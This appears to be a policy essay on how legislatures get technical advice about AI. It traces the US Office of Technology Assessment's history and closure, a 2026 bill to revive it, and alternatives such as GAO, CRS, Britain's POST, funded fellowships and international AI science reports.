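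Legislators don't need to answer such questions themselves if they have advisers they trust. Sean Casten, a Democratic congressman, is confident that he can evaluate energy technologies but claims no such expertise in cybersecurity (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Testing bodies such as AISI employ people who could help, but these bodies are part of the executive, which legislatures are supposed to check. Companies will also explain their technology to anyone in Congress for free. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) cites a count of about 360 lobbyists from the six largest technology companies, or one for every 1.5 members.

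### What makes advice usable

Decision-makers often ignore good science. To find out why, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management in the United States, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that advice needs three attributes:

- Salience: it bears on a choice the person has to make, and it arrives in time.
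- Credibility: the person believes it is technically sound.
- Legitimacy: the person thinks the process behind it was fair and took different interests into account.

Advice that falls well short on any of these attributes is likely to fail, even if it is otherwise good. For instance, governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its scientists had answered questions that few governments were asking. The attributes also depend on the audience, so one party can distrust a report that the other finds credible.

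Improving one attribute often damages another. If legislators help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Keeping scientists away from politicians removes that suspicion but makes an irrelevant report more likely. Inviting more interest groups may make the process fairer but shift the study away from what legislators wanted to know. Cash and colleagues also found measures that improve two attributes together, so the trade-offs are not inevitable. None of their cases concerned advice on AI, but the history of Congress's technology office fits their test well.

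### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Technology assessment is expert analysis, for decision-makers, of what a technology can do and what its consequences may be. In the 1960s Congress got most of its technical advice from the executive agencies whose budgets it was supposed to scrutinise. Representatives Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, and Charles Mosher, a Republican, spent years building support for an independent source, and in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

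The office had a bad start. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) credits OTA's recovery to greater distance between the politicians and the analysts. The board stopped hiring staff and choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept out of partisan fights.

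Three features of the office helped it win trust. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, so neither party could control it alone. For each major study, it put together a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed, so its reports were less likely to overlook a serious objection. Its reports also set out policy options without recommending one. An interview in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* describes this as a way to stay out of arguments about values. A report on frontier models in this style might explain what a mandatory test would detect and cost, and leave Congress to decide how much risk to accept.

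The hardest test of OTA's independence came in 1984, over President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, often called Star Wars. The physicist Ashton Carter, under contract to OTA, wrote the background paper *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984). It concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Defense Department formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors", but OTA refused.

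The refusal probably strengthened OTA's credibility among scientists, since an office that withdrew papers on request would be worthless as a check on the executive. But it lost the office some legitimacy among conservatives. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* cited the paper as a reason to doubt OTA's fairness, and reported that Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican, had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the office's operations. Hatch later joined OTA's board, so at least one prominent critic changed his mind.

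### Why Congress closed it

By March 1995 OTA had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, and was producing about 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Republicans had just won both chambers of Congress on a promise to shrink government. On 20 July the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment that would have saved the office, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported. OTA closed at the end of September.

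Moran blames the conservative movement, particularly House Speaker Newt Gingrich, for destroying a successful source of independent advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The small saving supports the view that the motive was political. OTA cost about one dollar in every 69,000 of federal spending, and Harvard's Ash Center (2024) calls the cut largely symbolic. But opinion on OTA did not divide neatly by party. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* lists the Republicans Charles Grassley and Ted Stevens among its supporters and the Democrat Harry Reid among its critics. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, praised its "great distinction" in *In Memoriam* (1995).

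The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for a new office, argues that OTA closed because too few members used it. The office worked mainly for committees, so an ordinary member might never ask it for anything. A full assessment often took 18 months or more, by which time the committee might have moved on. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* says that OTA's nearly 800 reports only occasionally had clear effects in Congress. Defenders could point to large individual successes, such as a review of the Social Security Administration's plans for new computers, which they credited with saving $368 million, nearly 17 times OTA's last annual budget. But few voters or members had heard of the review.

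These explanations are compatible. Republican leaders wanted a symbolic cut, and OTA was an easy target because most members would not miss it. The same Congress cut the budget of the much larger Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, by about a quarter, but did not close it. The House also initially voted to move OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions on every subject, and to provide $15 million for it. This suggests many members objected more to a separate office than to technical advice.

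Cash and colleagues' test helps explain how OTA's recovery may have contributed to its closure. Taking politicians out of the daily work made the reports more credible, but it left fewer members of Congress with a personal stake in them.

### The bill for a Congressional Office of Technology

On 29 October 2026, Mark Takano, three other Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 10946, would require the office to answer questions within two weeks. The office could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding.

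The deadline addresses OTA's worst fault. When METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, a member could have asked the new office how strong the evidence was and received an answer by 19 November. The office would still produce longer studies. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes a fast-track service alongside comprehensive assessments.

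Takano's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), includes other ways to create demand. Any member could have requested an assessment, and the office would have tried to carry out equal numbers for each party. It would also have given briefings and helped with draft bills without needing the board's approval. Each year the board would have reported how many requests the office received, so its supporters could have seen early if members were losing interest.

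However, answering quickly puts the office's credibility at risk. Nobody can assemble a panel of people who disagree, hear their views and send a draft for review in two weeks. A wrong answer about a frontier model could do lasting damage to a new office, especially if the member who asked for it had already used it in a speech. The office could reduce this risk by labelling quick answers as provisional, stating how confident it is, and publishing corrections. It would also have to admit when it can't get the evidence it needs. In the METR example, staff working from public documents would have faced the same redactions as everyone else.

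Staff on leave from industry would bring recent knowledge that career officials may lack, but an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI should not advise Congress on a bill to regulate it. Academics can have similar conflicts if a developer funds their laboratory. The office could keep such people away from questions that affect their employers, though on frontier AI that might leave them with little to do. With a one-year limit, many would also leave just as they had learned how Congress works. A permanent core staff would help with both problems, but it would need reliable funding.

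Money is the main obstacle. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for $6 million after an earlier attempt cleared a committee by voice vote but was left out of the final law. OTA's last budget would be worth about $47 million today. At OTA's cost per employee, $6 million would pay for roughly two dozen people, who would have to cover fusion and biotechnology as well as AI.

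The bill also has very little time to pass before it lapses at the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027, and similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses. Its sponsors would probably do better to seek a small appropriation next year, so members could try the service before deciding whether to expand it.

### Offices that already exist

OTA's opponents said in 1995 that other agencies could do its work, and Congress has mostly relied on them since. Legislators' sources of technical advice now vary greatly in size and speed.

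| Source of advice | Size | Who sets the questions | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA in 1995 | 190 staff, $22 million a year | Mainly committees | Often 18 months or more for a full assessment |
| GAO's science and technology team | More than 100 staff | Mainly committees, or Congress by law | Months to more than a year |
| CRS | Roughly 600 staff and $136 million a year, for all subjects | Any member or committee | Hours to weeks |
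| Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | A small staff plus visiting doctoral students | A board of parliamentarians and outside experts | About three months for a standard briefing |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | The chair and writers, within a remit agreed by governments | Yearly, with shorter updates |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 members | The panel, within a UN mandate | Yearly |

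GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year (Sargent, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020). In 2019 it set up a dedicated team of 49 and planned to expand it to 140. The team has since studied how companies train generative AI and how it affects people and the environment. GAO's reputation for careful auditing makes its work credible to both parties, but its reviews take so long that a report on AI can be out of date when it appears.

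GAO also has the legal power to inspect federal agencies' records, which a fellow or a panel of professors lacks. Congress could ask GAO to examine the unreleased federal testing framework and report on whether officials apply it consistently. The executive can resist some requests, particularly those involving intelligence, and GAO generally has no such power over private developers. But a GAO review would be a practical way for Congress to check the government's AI safety work without creating a new office.

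The Congressional Research Service (CRS) does best on salience, because any member of Congress can call it about tomorrow's vote and get a confidential answer. It serves both parties, which helps its legitimacy. But its analysts mostly interpret other people's research and cover everything from farm subsidies to treaties, so they can't examine each new AI model in depth.

In a 2019 review requested by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service (CRS). According to CRS's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the review did not assess reopening the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because Congress had been building up GAO instead. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) largely attributes the failure of a push to fund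 OTA that year to the review. Because the review never compared a new office with the alternatives, it is weak evidence against creating one.

The academy also suggested a science and technology adviser for Congress. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) revives that idea as a central, nonpartisan hub that would connect congressional offices with scientific resources. A hub would help a new member who doesn't know whom to call, but would help less when a committee needs someone to spend six months on a difficult question.

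In Britain, a group of parliamentarians impressed by OTA helped to found the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989, at first with donated money. Parliament later took over the funding and made the office permanent. POST mostly produces short briefings, each on one subject. The writers read the research, interview people in universities, industry, government and campaign groups, and send the draft to outside reviewers. Visiting doctoral students write many of the briefings during placements of about three months, which keeps costs low.

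Briefings from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) are a sensible compromise between speed and care. POST published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on policy the following month, soon after the Bletchley summit. Its briefings are short enough for a busy MP to read, and they avoid recommendations. They can't offer the depth of a study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, and a general briefing on AI may not help an MP with a particular amendment. POST's survival for more than three decades suggests that a small service can keep its supporters, though it doesn't show how often a briefing changes a law.

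### Fellows and their funders

Placement fellowships put scientists and engineers in legislators' offices, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent fellows to Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. Their advice is highly relevant to legislators' work because a fellow may sit beside the person drafting the bill. But a fellow works for one member, so colleagues in the other party have little reason to trust the advice, and nobody outside the office reviews it.

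The funding causes further distrust. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared the fellows would draw attention away from present harms and towards catastrophic risks, and favour licensing rules that suited the leading developers. Horizon denied that its funders directed the fellows' work. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AI fellows placed by AAAS.

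Neither report showed that a funder had dictated a fellow's advice, though funders gain some influence by choosing the subjects. Congress could end most of this dispute by paying the fellows itself. The $6 million that OTA's supporters requested would cover about 40 people at $150,000 each, including benefits. Fellows could help members ask better questions of an office that serves both parties, but they can't replace it.

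### International scientific reports

Governments commissioned Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit. About 100 independent experts contribute, and AISI houses the secretariat in London. The European Union, the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the governments that back the report nominated advisers to review drafts. The writers control the content. Like OTA's reports, it does not recommend policies.

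The report's broad authorship makes it credible, and legislatures that could never afford an office of their own can use it for free. But it has trouble keeping up with AI development. As the writers finished the first full edition, published in January 2025, OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team issued two shorter updates that autumn. The second edition came out in February 2026, months before the Hugging Face breach, so it could not cover it.

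There is little evidence that the report has been used. The Carnegie report on California's SB 53 adopted its idea of an "evidence dilemma", so it has reached at least some people who advise legislators, but it is hard to name a law that it changed. Its political support has also weakened. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, although American scientists still contributed. A member of Congress who distrusts international bodies may therefore dismiss findings they would accept from GAO.

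The UN General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes a yearly report on civilian AI that can inform policy but must not prescribe it.

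The limit on nationality makes the panel fairer to countries that train no frontier models but live with their effects. It also restricts how many specialists can come from the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The panel may have less technical depth as a result, though members can consult people outside it. The large UN majorities in favor of the panel will not persuade an American legislator whose government voted against it, but they may matter a great deal to a parliament in Africa or Latin America that had no part in the Bletchley summit.

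Neither international body can tell a legislator whether to accept the word "imminent" in a particular bill. Someone who works for the legislature has to read the science, find out what the drafters meant and explain the word's likely effect before the vote.
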